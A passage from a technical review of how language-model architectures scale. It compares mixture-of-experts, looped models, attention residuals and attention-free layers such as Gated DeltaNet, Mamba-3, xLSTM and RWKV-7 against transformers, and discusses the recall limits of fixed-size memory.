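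$$L = \frac{a}{N_{\text{total}}^{0.105}} + \frac{b}{D^{0.207}} + \frac{c}{(1-S)^{0.125}} + \frac{j}{(1-S)^{0.557}\,N_{\text{total}}^{0.170}\,G^{0.951}} + e$$

Here are the losses it gives for the example, with experts an eighth of the usual width.

| Model, trained on 10 trillion tokens | Training operations | Loss from the fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 50 billion parameters | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.33 |
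| Mixture of experts, 1 trillion total, 50 billion active | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.23 |
| Dense, 1 trillion parameters | $6 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.15 |

The mixture falls about halfway between the two dense models. These numbers are only an illustration, because the example is far larger than any model in the fit and the fit included no dense models.

### Does the gain from experts grow with scale?

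The most direct evidence that sparsity affects how much a model gains from compute comes from Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, they trained more than 300 models to measure how many times as much compute a dense transformer needs to reach the same loss as a mixture of experts. They first worked out good learning rates, batch sizes and splits between model size and data for each kind of model. For the same total compute, the best mixture of experts did less arithmetic per token than the best dense model and trained on more text, about 50% more at $10^{20}$ operations.

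At every budget from $10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, the sparsest design, which used only 0.8 percent of its experts for each token, had the lowest loss. Making the experts smaller and more numerous helped up to a point and then hurt. Moonshot AI credits a sparser expert design with part of the training efficiency of its Kimi K3 model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

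The multiplier also grew with compute. For a model that uses 3.1 percent of its experts, the fitted coefficients imply that it rises by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. A scaling exponent about a tenth larger than the dense model's would have the same effect. At $10^{22}$ operations, the formula predicts a multiplier above seven.

Tian and colleagues checked this prediction with one pair of models. An expert model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters reached a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, but the expert model used about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence that the gain is large, but a single pair can't show that it keeps growing. The comparison also didn't give each design its own best split between size and data. The scaling curves behind the prediction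 left out the irreducible loss, which makes long extrapolations less reliable.

Sarkar and colleagues' law implies the opposite in the very long run. Its third term depends only on sparsity, so it doesn't shrink as the model and dataset grow. With 95 percent of parameters idle, the term puts the eventual floor on loss about 0.08 above a dense model's. Taken literally, a mixture with fixed sparsity would plateau early, which is the strongest form of failing to scale. But this is a weak reason to expect a plateau, because the data don't determine the term's coefficients separately and the fitted models were far too small to approach the floor.

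According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), a 2022 study also found diminishing returns from routing as models grew, but it kept the dataset fixed. If expert models benefit from more text than dense ones, as Tian and colleagues found, a fixed dataset would hold them back more as they grew. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the scaling law's constants and leave its exponents unchanged.

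Hardware sets a more immediate limit on sparsity. Experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to move between them, and the chips spend part of their time waiting. Sarkar and colleagues considered four machines with Nvidia B200 chips running for five days. If only operations are counted, the best design within their range left 98.5 percent of parameters idle. But above 96 percent, the machines couldn't complete the planned $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations in time. Given the same machines and the same five days, a less sparse design had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the 98.5 percent design.

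### Looped models

Looped models do the reverse of what experts do. They add compute but not parameters, which saves memory.

Such models have often been unstable in training. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced the problem to how the vectors change between passes. In their design, the first third of the layers runs once and produces a vector $e$, the middle third runs repeatedly, and the last third runs once. The vector $h$ inside the loop changes as

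$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)$$

where $R$ stands for the work of the transformer layers. If $A$ multiplies some direction by 1.5, eight passes enlarge it about 26 times. In runs that broke down, $A$ had learned factors of one or more. Parcae forces every factor to lie between zero and one, like the entries of an LSTM's forget gate. It trained successfully at all five learning rates that Prairie and colleagues tried, while the unmodified looped model failed at four of them. This supports the idea that stable signals are much of what makes a design scalable, since both versions had the same attention layers.

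Parcae, a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 28.4 on Core, a collection of language tests. An ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, trained on the same amount of data, scored 25.5. But Parcae runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so a forward pass through the layers takes about 3.3 times as much compute.

Prairie and colleagues also compared models at equal compute, though only with the number of parameters fixed at 140 million or 370 million. The best number of loops grew as $C^{0.40}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.78}$, so with ten times the compute, it is best to use about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as many tokens. (The product is more than ten because only part of the network loops.) Looping gave a lower loss than using all the compute to train on more tokens. On Core, looping scored higher at four of the nine compute budgets,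 lower at four and the same at one. It scored higher at the largest budget for each model size.

The experiments don't compare looped models with a larger ordinary transformer. At the largest compute budget, an unlooped model with 140 million parameters trains on roughly 75 billion tokens, or more than 500 per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20. Anyone able to add parameters would have switched to a larger model long before that point. The experiments show that looping is a good use of extra compute when memory is limited, but not that it improves the scaling exponent when the parameter count can grow. Prairie and colleagues left the joint trade-off between parameters, data and loops to later work.

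As a trained model runs more loops, its loss falls exponentially towards a floor, and the gains fade at about the number of loops used in training.

### Attention residuals

Each layer of a standard transformer adds its output to its input, so later layers receive only an unweighted sum of all earlier outputs. As this sum grows with depth, a late layer has to produce a large output to make any difference, and information from early layers is diluted. This may also be why Fahim and Karim's 64-layer model did so badly.

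The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the sum with a weighted average. The group, which belongs to Moonshot AI, gave each stage a learned query $w_l$ and compared it with the normalised outputs $v_i$ of all earlier stages:

$$h_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{\exp(w_l^{\mathsf T}\, \text{norm}(v_i))}{\sum_{j<l} \exp(w_l^{\mathsf T}\, \text{norm}(v_j))}$$

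This is softmax attention across layers, whereas ordinary self-attention works across tokens. Storing every output takes a lot of memory in large training runs, so another version saves memory by grouping the stages into about eight blocks, summing the outputs within each block and attending to the sums.

The Kimi Team trained models at five sizes, from 194 million to 528 million active parameters, with settings chosen for the standard design. The fitted loss curves were $1.891\,C^{-0.057}$ for the standard design and $1.870\,C^{-0.058}$ for the block version, with $C$ in units of $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. At the largest budget, about $4.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, the standard design would have needed 1.25 times the compute to match the block version's loss.

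The exponents are the same to within rounding, so attention residuals seem to have changed the coefficient. But the experiment covered only about a tenfold range of compute, which is too small to detect a difference of 0.001 between the exponents. If that difference were real, it would raise the multiplier by about another 13 percent after a thousandfold increase in compute.

Other groups have confirmed the benefit. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, measured an average multiplier of 1.35 across four model sizes, and 1.58 for their own extension, which runs several such averages side by side. They were promoting a rival design, so they had no obvious reason to overstate the original's benefit. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, tested 32 variants in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and all beat the standard design.

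The saving in operations may not shorten training. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) found that attention residuals trained at 0.55 to 0.88 times the speed of a standard transformer, even with specially written software. A compute multiplier of 1.25 saves time only if training runs at more than 0.8 times the standard transformer's speed. The Kimi Team reports a slowdown of less than 4 percent for its block version.

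Attention residuals also made the best shape deeper and narrower. The Kimi Team compared 25 shapes at a fixed compute budget. The best ratio of width to depth was about 60 for the standard design, close to Liu and Gore's 64, and about 45 for the better design, which used attention residuals.

That direction fits poorly with Liu and Gore's expectation that such changes would mostly affect the depth coefficient $c_\ell$, because a smaller $c_\ell$ raises the best ratio in their formula. A smaller width coefficient would lower the ratio, and such a change makes some sense if keeping layers' outputs separate relieves the crowding in a single shared vector. But the tested ratios were 15 apart, and neighbouring shapes differed by only a few thousandths in loss, so the shift may be smaller than it looks.

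### Coefficients and exponents

| Change | Compute range of the scaling experiments | What it seems to change |
|---|---|---|
| Width and depth | Varied, with models up to 7 billion parameters in the widest test of shape | The coefficient, if the best ratio is constant |
| Mixture of experts | About 300-fold, plus one larger pair | The coefficient, and perhaps the exponent |
| Looping | 64-fold at 140 million parameters, fourfold at 370 million | Unknown for models free to add parameters |
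| Attention residuals | About tenfold | The coefficient |

Only the mixture-of-experts multiplier clearly grew within the tested range, which is the best evidence here against Liu and Gore's prediction. That evidence isn't decisive, because a 300-fold range is short and the true irreducible loss is unknown. The ranges for looping and attention residuals are too narrow to rule out a small change in the exponent.

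A fair comparison between attention and its alternatives has to give the models being compared the same sparsity. The sevenfold gain from experts is about as large as the gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and transformers at the easier of their two loss targets. An attention-free model with sparse experts could therefore beat a dense transformer even if removing attention had made it much worse.

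## Can models without attention match transformers as they grow?

The attention-free language models discussed so far, such as the LSTM and Performer, are old designs that fell behind transformers in several tests. In tests with up to 7 billion parameters, the best newer ones reach about the same loss as transformers of similar size, and sometimes a slightly lower one. Like the LSTM, they use fixed-state layers, which summarise the preceding text in a memory of constant size. But their memory is much larger, they control it more precisely, and a graphics processor can train them on many tokens at once.

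### A running memory instead of a list

Ordinary self-attention has to keep the key and value of every earlier token, because each new query gives those tokens new weights. Linear attention has no softmax, so its output for token $t$ is simply

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^{\mathsf T} q_t)$$

The product in brackets is a single number, so we can move the brackets and take the query out of the sum:

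$$o_t = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^{\mathsf T}\right) q_t = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\mathsf T}$$

Each $v_i k_i^{\mathsf T}$ is a matrix that links one key to one value, and $S_t$ is their sum. To process a new token, the layer adds one more matrix to $S$ and multiplies the result by the query. It doesn't need the earlier tokens, so the work per token stays the same however long the text gets. Softmax prevents this rearrangement because it exponentiates the product of key and query, and after that the two can't be separated.

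The drawback is that the links share one matrix. If the keys have length one and are all at right angles, multiplying $S$ by a key returns exactly the value stored under it. But at most $d$ keys with $d$ entries can all be at right angles. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, point out that once a text has more than $d$ tokens, stored items must interfere. Plain linear attention also never removes anything from $S$, and it models language much worse than a transformer.

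### Forgetting and the delta rule

For example, suppose values are single numbers and keys have two entries. The layer has stored $x = 3$ under the key $(1, 0)$ and $y = 5$ under $(0, 1)$, so its memory is $S = (3, 5)$. Later in the text, $x$ changes to 7. Plain linear attention adds the new value to the old one, so a query for $x$ returns 10 instead of 7.

One remedy is to shrink the whole memory a little before each addition. Mamba-2, a widely used attention-free design, does this with a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token:

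$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\mathsf T}$$

With $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the query for $x$ returns 8.5, which is closer to 7, but $y$ has dropped to 2.5 even though the text never changed it.

The delta rule is more selective. The layer first looks up what it has stored under the new key, which is $S_{t-1}k_t$, and then corrects only that:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\mathsf T}$$

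The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to replace. This is the same as one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the stored value and the new one, so in effect the layer trains a small model of the text as it reads. The delta rule has the opposite weakness to decay, because it changes one item at a time and can't quickly clear the memory when the subject changes. Yang and her co-authors therefore combined the two in Gated DeltaNet:

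$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\mathsf T}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The bracket erases what was stored under the key, $\alpha_t$ shrinks everything else, and the last term writes the new value.

| Update rule | Query for $x$ (should be 7) | Query for $y$ (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 10 | 5 |
| Decay only, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 8.5 | 2.5 |
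| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | 7 | 5 |
| Gated DeltaNet, $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$ | 7 | 4.5 |

Even the delta rule can't increase how much the memory can hold. Suppose the memory is $(7, 5)$ and a third fact arrives, with value 2 and key $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $\beta = 1$ and no decay, the memory becomes $(3.28, 0.04)$. A query for the new fact correctly returns 2, but $x$ has changed from 7 to 3.28 and $y$ from 5 to 0.04. Real layers have many heads and keys with about a hundred entries, so they can hold far more facts before new ones corrupt the old, but they have the same kind of limit.

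### State-space models

Mamba and its successors came from a different field, the mathematics of signals. A state-space model describes a hidden state $h$ that changes continuously as an input $x$ arrives:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = A h + B x, \qquad y = C^{\mathsf T} h$$

To apply this to text, the layer moves forward by a step of size $\Delta_t$ for each token. According to Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, the released code of the first two Mamba versions uses

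$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad \text{where } \alpha_t = e^{\Delta_t A_t}$$

$A_t$ is negative, so $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the decay. The layer computes the step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token. If $A_t = -1$, a step of 0.1 keeps 90 percent of the old state, while a step of 2 keeps only 14 percent and writes the new token 20 times as strongly. Earlier state-space models used the same step for every token, so they couldn't adjust what they kept based on the content of the text.

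If we treat $B$ as the key, $x$ as the value and $C$ as the query, this is linear attention with decay. The two lines of research had produced nearly the same layer. The extended LSTM, or xLSTM, belongs to the same family. Its large versions use a gated matrix as memory, which makes them closer to linear attention than to the 1997 LSTM.

### Why these layers train in parallel

A modern fixed-state layer computes $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$, the keys and the values from its inputs alone, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on its previous output. The fixed-state layer's inputs are all available at once during training.

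The updates themselves still form a chain, but each one only multiplies the memory by some matrix $M$ and adds another matrix $W$. Two such updates in a row are equivalent to a single update of the same form:

$$(S M_1 + W_1) M_2 + W_2 = S\,(M_1 M_2) + (W_1 M_2 + W_2)$$

A computer can therefore merge many updates before computing $S$. An LSTM's updates don't merge like this, because the old state also passes through the nonlinear functions that set the gates.

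In practice, the software cuts the text into chunks. It compares every token with the earlier ones in its chunk, much as attention does, and passes only $S$ from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens takes 128 sequential steps instead of 8,192. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast.

The delta rule was harder to speed up because its $M$ mixes the entries of the memory, and multiplying dozens of such matrices takes a lot of computation. Language models rarely used it until 2024, when Yang and other co-workers showed how to write the product of a whole chunk's matrices compactly.

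### How much memory the layers need

The saving during use is very large. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give figures for the 7-billion-parameter models of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory. A full attention layer with 32 heads stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every head and token. At 32,768 tokens that makes

$$2 \times 32 \times 128 \times 32{,}768 \approx 268 \text{ million numbers}$$

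or 512 MiB at two bytes per number. A Gated DeltaNet layer with 30 heads stores one matrix of 96 by 192 numbers per head, about 553,000 numbers in all.

| Type of layer | Memory at 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full attention, 32 heads | 512 MiB |
| Full attention, heads share 8 sets of keys and values | 128 MiB |
| Attention to the last 4,096 tokens only, 8 shared sets | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.05 MiB |

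The full attention layer in the first row stores 8,192 numbers per token, so it needs more memory than Gated DeltaNet after 68 tokens. Gated DeltaNet's memory stays at 1.05 MiB however long the text is. Because their memory is fixed, such layers have trouble retrieving exact details from long texts.

### The xLSTM scaling laws

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest systematic comparison. It covers 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. The largest run used $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The two designs had the same overall layout and differed mainly in how they combined information across tokens. The paper counts every operation, including the comparisons between tokens that the formula $6ND$ leaves out.

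They analysed the results in two ways. In one set of runs, they fixed the number of training tokens per parameter, from 22 up to 2,200, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula with one extra exponent, $\gamma$:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

In the other set, they fixed the compute budget and varied the model size. At each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best size.

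The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget, over a range of more than four orders of magnitude. For a given budget, the best xLSTM was also larger than the best transformer, while the best number of tokens was about the same for both. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against size for the best models, both designs fell close to a single line, so an xLSTM and a transformer of the same size have about the same loss when each is trained optimally. The xLSTM has a lower loss at equal compute because it uses less compute to mix tokens, which leaves more for a larger network.

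Results at different context lengths support this explanation. Beck and colleagues repeated the experiment with contexts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens as well as the usual 8,192. As the context grew, the best transformer for a given budget became much smaller and trained on fewer tokens, because attention used more of the budget. The best xLSTM hardly changed. It outperformed the transformer at all three lengths, and by a wider margin at the longer ones.

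The scaling exponents were nearly equal. For a simple power law in compute, they ranged from 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer and from 0.046 to 0.047 for the xLSTM. The transformer's exponent was slightly higher at every ratio of tokens to parameters where Beck and colleagues measured both. At the widest gap, 0.050 against 0.047, the xLSTM's compute advantage would shrink by about a third for every thousandfold increase in its compute budget.

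That small difference could be partly an artefact, because the power law left out the irreducible loss, and this omission makes the design with the lower loss seem to improve more slowly. The fit with $\gamma$ includes a constant for the irreducible loss, which is 1.07 to 1.20 for the xLSTM, depending on how the fit treats outliers. This fit implies an xLSTM compute exponent of about 0.08 to 0.09, nearly twice the exponent from the simple power law.

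### How strong is the xLSTM result?

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* reports a much larger experiment than any of the LSTM comparisons, and it appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. But the researchers also develop xLSTM, at the University of Linz and the company NXAI, and they took the training recipe for both the xLSTMs and the transformers from their earlier work on a 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. They did tune learning rates at selected sizes, and the best transformer size grew with compute almost exactly as an earlier independent study had found. This match suggests the transformers trained normally, but it doesn't show that they were as good as transformers can be.

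The choice of baseline matters more. The transformer followed Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, with full attention in every layer. By Kaplan and colleagues' method of counting, attention over a context of 8,192 tokens adds 89 percent to the computation done by the layers' weight matrices in a network 768 units wide, but only 17 percent in one 4,096 units wide. Small transformers in such a test are therefore at a large disadvantage that shrinks as they get wider, which could also explain why the transformer's loss seemed to fall slightly faster with compute.

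Many newer transformers avoid much of the extra compute that attention needs at long contexts. In AI2's Olmo 3, for example, three quarters of the layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. The xLSTM would probably have had a smaller lead over such a model, and might have had none at short contexts. The result is still good evidence against the idea that only self-attention scales, since the xLSTM would have matched the transformer at equal size even without its savings in compute.

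Beck and colleagues measured only loss. Most tokens in ordinary text are predictable from grammar, general knowledge and the last few sentences, so a model can have a low average loss and still fail to predict the occasional token that repeats a name or number from many pages earlier. Tay and colleagues' results for MLP-Mixer had already shown that models with the same loss can differ in ability.

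### A test by an outside laboratory

Merrill and colleagues at AI2 compared a transformer based on Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, neither of which AI2 invented. They trained each design at seven sizes with the same data and optimiser settings, then measured how well it predicted text from tests of maths, code and general questions. The scores are in bits per byte, where lower is better.

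| Nominal size | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.155 | 1.080 | 1.146 |
| 190 million | 0.950 | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| 370 million | 0.839 | 0.795 | 0.843 |
| 760 million | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.750 |
| 1 billion | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.718 |

Gated DeltaNet did better than the transformer at every size, but its lead shrank from 6 percent to less than 1 percent as the models grew. Mamba-2 started slightly ahead and ended 5 percent behind. If these trends continued, the transformer would soon overtake Gated DeltaNet too. Gated DeltaNet's true lead was probably even smaller, because models in the same row had somewhat different numbers of parameters, and a Gated DeltaNet layer has more than the attention layer it replaces.

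The scaling laws that Merrill and colleagues fitted to the loss give a different forecast. To reach a loss of 2.474, a Gated DeltaNet model with 1 billion parameters would need about 1.2 times as many tokens as a transformer of that size, but at 70 billion parameters the transformer would need 1.7 times as many as Gated DeltaNet. The size exponent was lower for Gated DeltaNet (0.183 against 0.252) and the data exponent slightly higher (0.227 against 0.213), but the uncertainties were so wide that neither difference is reliable. The forecast is weak evidence against the trend in the measured scores because it is for a model 70 times larger than any in the fit. That trend is also uncertain, since it rests mainly on the largest two or three sizes. We can't tell from this experiment which design would perform better at 70 billion parameters.

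### From Mamba to Mamba-3

Attention-free models clearly trailed transformers on language until Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in 2023, which narrowed the gap by letting each token control what the memory keeps. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how far various models could compress text written in 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. The original Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters compressed the text to 8.41 percent of its size, and a 2023 Pythia transformer with as many parameters reached 8.67 percent. But Llama 3.2, a newer transformer of about 3 billion parameters, reached 7.57 percent, so later changes in training and data have made a bigger difference than the choice between those two architectures.

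Mamba-3, from a team that includes Gu and Dao, changes the update in three ways. It blends each token's contribution with the previous token's. It also lets the memory rotate as well as fade, which helps with tasks that require tracking a changing state. An optional third change lets a layer write four key-value pairs per token instead of one, while the memory stays the same size.

Lahoti and colleagues trained all the designs on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They reported perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

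| Parameters | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-3 | Mamba-3, four pairs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 16.89 | 16.76 | 16.52 | 16.59 | 16.46 |
| 440 million | 13.03 | 13.00 | 13.01 | 12.87 | 12.72 |
| 880 million | 11.42 | 11.35 | 11.37 | 11.23 | 11.11 |
| 1.5 billion | 10.51 | 10.47 | 10.45 | 10.35 | 10.24 |

The best Mamba-3 model had a loss 0.024 to 0.028 lower than the transformer's at every size, and the gap showed no trend as the models grew. Going from 880 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the transformer's loss by 0.083, so Mamba-3's lead is about a third of that improvement. At the largest size, Mamba-3 also averaged 57.6 percent on a set of standard language tests, compared with 55.4 percent for the transformer.

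Contexts were only 2,048 tokens long, so the comparison did not reflect the extra computation attention needs on long texts. Lahoti and colleagues matched parameters and data but not compute, and the software for the four-pair version takes about twice as long to train that layer as the ordinary version. The ordinary Mamba-3 had a smaller lead, of 0.012 to 0.018. As in the xLSTM study, the design's own developers ran the test. The transformer remained far better at extracting facts from documents, scoring 58 percent on one test compared with 23 percent for the ordinary Mamba-3.

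### RWKV-7

RWKV is an attention-free family that an open-source project has developed over several years. Its seventh version uses a more flexible delta rule:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(\text{diag}(w_t) - \hat\kappa_t\,(a_t \odot \hat\kappa_t)^{\mathsf T}\right) + v_t \tilde k_t^{\mathsf T}$$

Gated DeltaNet has one decay rate per head, while RWKV-7 has a separate decay rate ($w_t$) and replacement strength ($a_t$) for each entry of the key. RWKV-7 can also erase under one key, $\hat\kappa_t$, and write under another, $\tilde k_t$.

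The largest model in the paper has 2.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5.6 trillion tokens. To save compute, the developers used the previous version of the architecture for the first 2.5 trillion tokens and then converted the weights. The model averaged 71.5 percent on nine English benchmarks. Qwen2.5-3B, a transformer from Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, averaged 71.4 percent.

RWKV-7 matched Qwen's average score with less than a third of the training data, but the two models learned from different texts, and their results on individual tests differed widely. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, RWKV-7 scored 55.0 percent and Qwen 65.7 percent, while RWKV-7 did better on common-sense questions. The two compressed text from 2025 almost equally well overall, to 7.74 and 7.66 percent of its original size, but Qwen was much better on computer code and RWKV-7 on fiction.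 These differences look more like effects of the training data than of the architecture. The result shows that an attention-free model can compete with good transformers of around 3 billion parameters, but not that it learns more from each token.

### The largest attention-free models

Falcon Mamba, a 2024 model that uses the first version of Mamba in every layer, came from one of the largest training runs without any attention. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which took roughly $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Merrill and colleagues tested both Falcon Mamba and Olmo 3 7B, a transformer with almost the same size, data and compute.

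The transformer, Olmo 3, scores far higher, especially in maths and code, but its lead may partly reflect a later stage of training on selected material. Merrill and colleagues also published Olmo 3's scores from before that stage.

| Group of tests | Falcon Mamba 7B | Olmo 3 7B before the later stage | Olmo 3 7B, final base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 33.7 | 23.3 | 54.6 |
| Code | 14.6 | 19.6 | 30.9 |
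| Science, multiple choice | 64.2 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 74.2 | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 68.5 | 72.5 |

Falcon Mamba did about as well as the earlier version of Olmo 3, so most of the gap between Falcon Mamba and the final Olmo 3 could come from the choice of training data. That doesn't explain the gap on long texts. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in a long context, Falcon Mamba scored 68 percent at 4,096 tokens and 24 percent at 16,384, while the final Olmo 3 scored 95 and 84 percent at the same lengths.

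The same evaluation gave a 7-billion-parameter xLSTM very low scores, but these are hard to trust. On LAMBADA, a standard test of predicting the last word of a passage, the xLSTM was correct only 20 percent of the time, compared with 32.5 percent for Lahoti and colleagues' smallest transformer, which has 180 million parameters. The xLSTM needed older software and was the only model run in 32-bit precision, so its setup may have been faulty.

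In August 2026, RWKV released a version of RWKV-7 with 7.2 billion parameters, but without benchmark results or a matched transformer. The most useful evidence at this size therefore still comes from the xLSTM study, which compared xLSTM with transformers trained on the same data. The study's largest run used about a seventh of the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022, and Falcon Mamba used less than half as much as Chinchilla. Qwen 3 8B, an ordinary transformer only slightly larger than Falcon Mamba, used about seven times as much compute as Falcon Mamba.

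## What can each kind of layer not compute?

Falcon Mamba's low scores on long texts could come from a training problem that scaling would fix, or from a limit that remains at any model size. Theorists have identified one such limit for each kind of layer. A fixed-state layer can't retain an arbitrarily long list. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can retain the list, but it probably can't follow an arbitrarily long series of ordered changes.

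### Lists longer than the memory

Suppose a model reads $n$ random bits and then has to report any one of them on request. There are $2^n$ possible strings of bits. If two of them left the model's memory in the same state, the model would give the same answers for both, and at least one answer would be wrong. The memory therefore needs at least $2^n$ states, which takes $n$ bits.

A layer with a fixed-size memory can hold only a limited amount of information, regardless of its update rule or how long it is trained. AI2's Gated DeltaNet layer stores 553,000 numbers, or about 8.8 million bits. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so one layer can hold at most about 590,000 such tokens. Full attention has no such limit because its memory grows with the text.

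Merrill and colleagues write that two 2024 papers, one by Jelassi and colleagues and one by Arora and colleagues, linked this bound to the trouble recurrent models have with copying a text or looking something up in it. Arora and colleagues argued in another paper that recall accounts for most of the difference in loss between linear recurrent models and transformers.

### How recall grows with memory

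The ceiling of 590,000 tokens assumes perfect storage, which no real layer achieves. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) works out how much memory a Mamba-like layer needs for a standard recall task. The prompt lists key-value pairs of tokens and then repeats some of the keys, and the model has to supply the matching values.

A simplified version of the argument starts from the memory matrix of linear attention. Let keys have $N$ entries and values $D$ entries, so the memory has $ND$ entries. Random vectors of these lengths typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/\sqrt{D}$. When the model looks up one of $F$ stored facts, the right value gets a score of about 1. The other facts add random noise of about $\sqrt{F/(ND)}$ to the score of every token. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, the highest of the noisy scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ times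 the typical noise. The right value wins if that is still below 1, which means

$$ND > 2F \ln V$$

The memory must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no method could improve on this by more than a constant factor. With this much memory, the method has a high probability of success on a random list. Their guarantee for every possible list needs far more memory, because in the worst case the noise from different facts adds up instead of partly cancelling.

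Koren and colleagues trained small Mamba models on lists of 16 facts. Accuracy followed the predicted curve as they varied $N$ and $D$, although they had to adjust a constant for the complete Mamba layer. When they translated a trained model's memory back into vocabulary terms, they recovered the table of keys and values, so the model had apparently learned the method the theory assumes.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) found the same pattern in other fixed-state layers. Plain linear attention needed about 32 memory entries per pair with a vocabulary of 8,192 and about 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. The formula gives 18 and 21, so the layer needed more memory than the formula gives, but the amount rose by a similar proportion. Increasing the parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million had little effect when memory size was fixed.

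They then tested a single layer with as much memory as one layer of their 340-million-parameter language models. At their ratio of 36 stored numbers per pair, it should hold about 3,600 pairs. Given 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens, a layer with the delta rule retrieved 3,442 and one with plain linear attention retrieved 3,018. The larger Gated DeltaNet layer would hold about 15,000 pairs at the same ratio. These capacities are far below the theoretical ceiling, because the 36 numbers take up 576 bits and each value carries only about 14 bits.

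Recall depends on memory size, so adding parameters improves it only if the memory grows too. Designers often keep the size of each head fixed and add heads as the network gets wider. With this design, a model that is ten times wider and ten times deeper has about a thousand times as many parameters but only a hundred times as much memory. Designers can also enlarge the heads, but a bigger memory takes more computation at every token.

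### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

If one layer can retrieve thousands of pairs, it is surprising that fixed-state models do so badly on texts of 16,000 tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto used language models trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web text to investigate why. They compared softmax attention with four fixed-state layers: DeltaNet, Gated Linear Attention, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which gives each entry of the key its own decay rate.

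They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a rare two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same context. They also tracked rare single tokens from their first mention to their second.

| Tokens | Share of text | Extra loss of the fixed-state models |
|---|---|---|
| All except recall tokens | 98.3% | -0.02 to 0.04 |
| Recall tokens | 1.7% | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Rare token repeated after a new word, at least 512 tokens later | 0.02% | 0.02 to 0.20 |
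| Rare token repeated after the same word, at least 512 tokens later | 0.02% | 0.52 to 0.85 |

Softmax attention had its largest advantage when the word before a distant token gave an exact cue. The same pattern appeared when Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer to a trivia question in a document and checked whether the model gave the replacement. With the original prompt, the transformer did so 16.4 percent of the time and KDA 14.4 percent. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8 and 60.3 percent.

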